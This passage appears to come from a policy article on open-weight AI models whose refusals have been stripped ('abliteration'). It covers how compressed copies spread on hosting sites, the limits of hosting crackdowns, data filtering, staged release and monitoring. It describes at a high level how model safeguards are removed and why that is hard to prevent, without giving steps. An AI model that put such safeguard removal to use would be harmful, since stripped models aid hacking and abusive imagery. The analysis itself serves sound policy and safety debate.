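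Image models may be easier to judge, because a variant tuned to produce sexual pictures of a particular person has an obvious purpose. Kapoor and colleagues consider a crackdown on such variants feasible and justified. Yet Transformer, the outlet that published Stokel-Walker's article, reported in June that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures.

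Even consistent removal would have limited effect on text models. 10a Labs traced about 1,800 compressed copies to 192 original models from a single maker, and argues that changes at the three accounts that do most of the compressing would affect availability more than action against the original makers. But one of those accounts has published more than 26,000 models, and closing it would remove far more harmless models than stripped ones. Others could also take over the compression, which is routine work. Hosting rules are more likely to stop a curious beginner than someone like BOSSAI's operator, who could run the stripping tool himself.

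### Filtering, staged release and monitoring

Developers filter training data before release, so stripping refusals does not undo the filtering. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was still a strong hacking model after filtering. Filtering also takes the material away from defenders, who would have to restore it the same way an attacker would.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups and looks for problems along the way. Sharing the weights with a select group is risky because one member can pass them on. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to approved applicants in 2023, and the weights soon spread beyond them. A developer could more safely offer the model as an online service for some months, study how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. The service would produce records of use, which nobody has for a downloaded model. But people who wanted privacy would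 avoid the service, so the records would miss some of the most likely offenders. A competitor might also publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

Andy Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn about stripped models. He said he would like a middle way between models that a developer fully controls and models with almost every restriction removed, so that people could customise a model while keeping some safeguards. Nobody has yet shown how to stop a user from removing the remaining safeguards.

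Monitoring preserves the benefits of openness and costs the least, but it can only inform decisions about later releases. If NTIA's approach had uncovered serious harm from GLM-5.3, no authority could have recalled the model. To be useful, a monitoring programme would need to set out in advance what evidence would lead to restrictions, and collect evidence that does not depend on developers' logs, such as police records of seized computers. 10a Labs suggests another source, the programs people build on stripped models, which reveal more about how the models are used than the models' own pages do. American restrictions would still not bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models.

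Other defences do not depend on which model an attacker uses. Bengio and colleagues list extra login checks, regular searches for weak points and offline backups, but caution that there is little evidence of how well these work against AI-assisted attacks. Such measures would at least have hindered the known attacks that relied on weak passwords.
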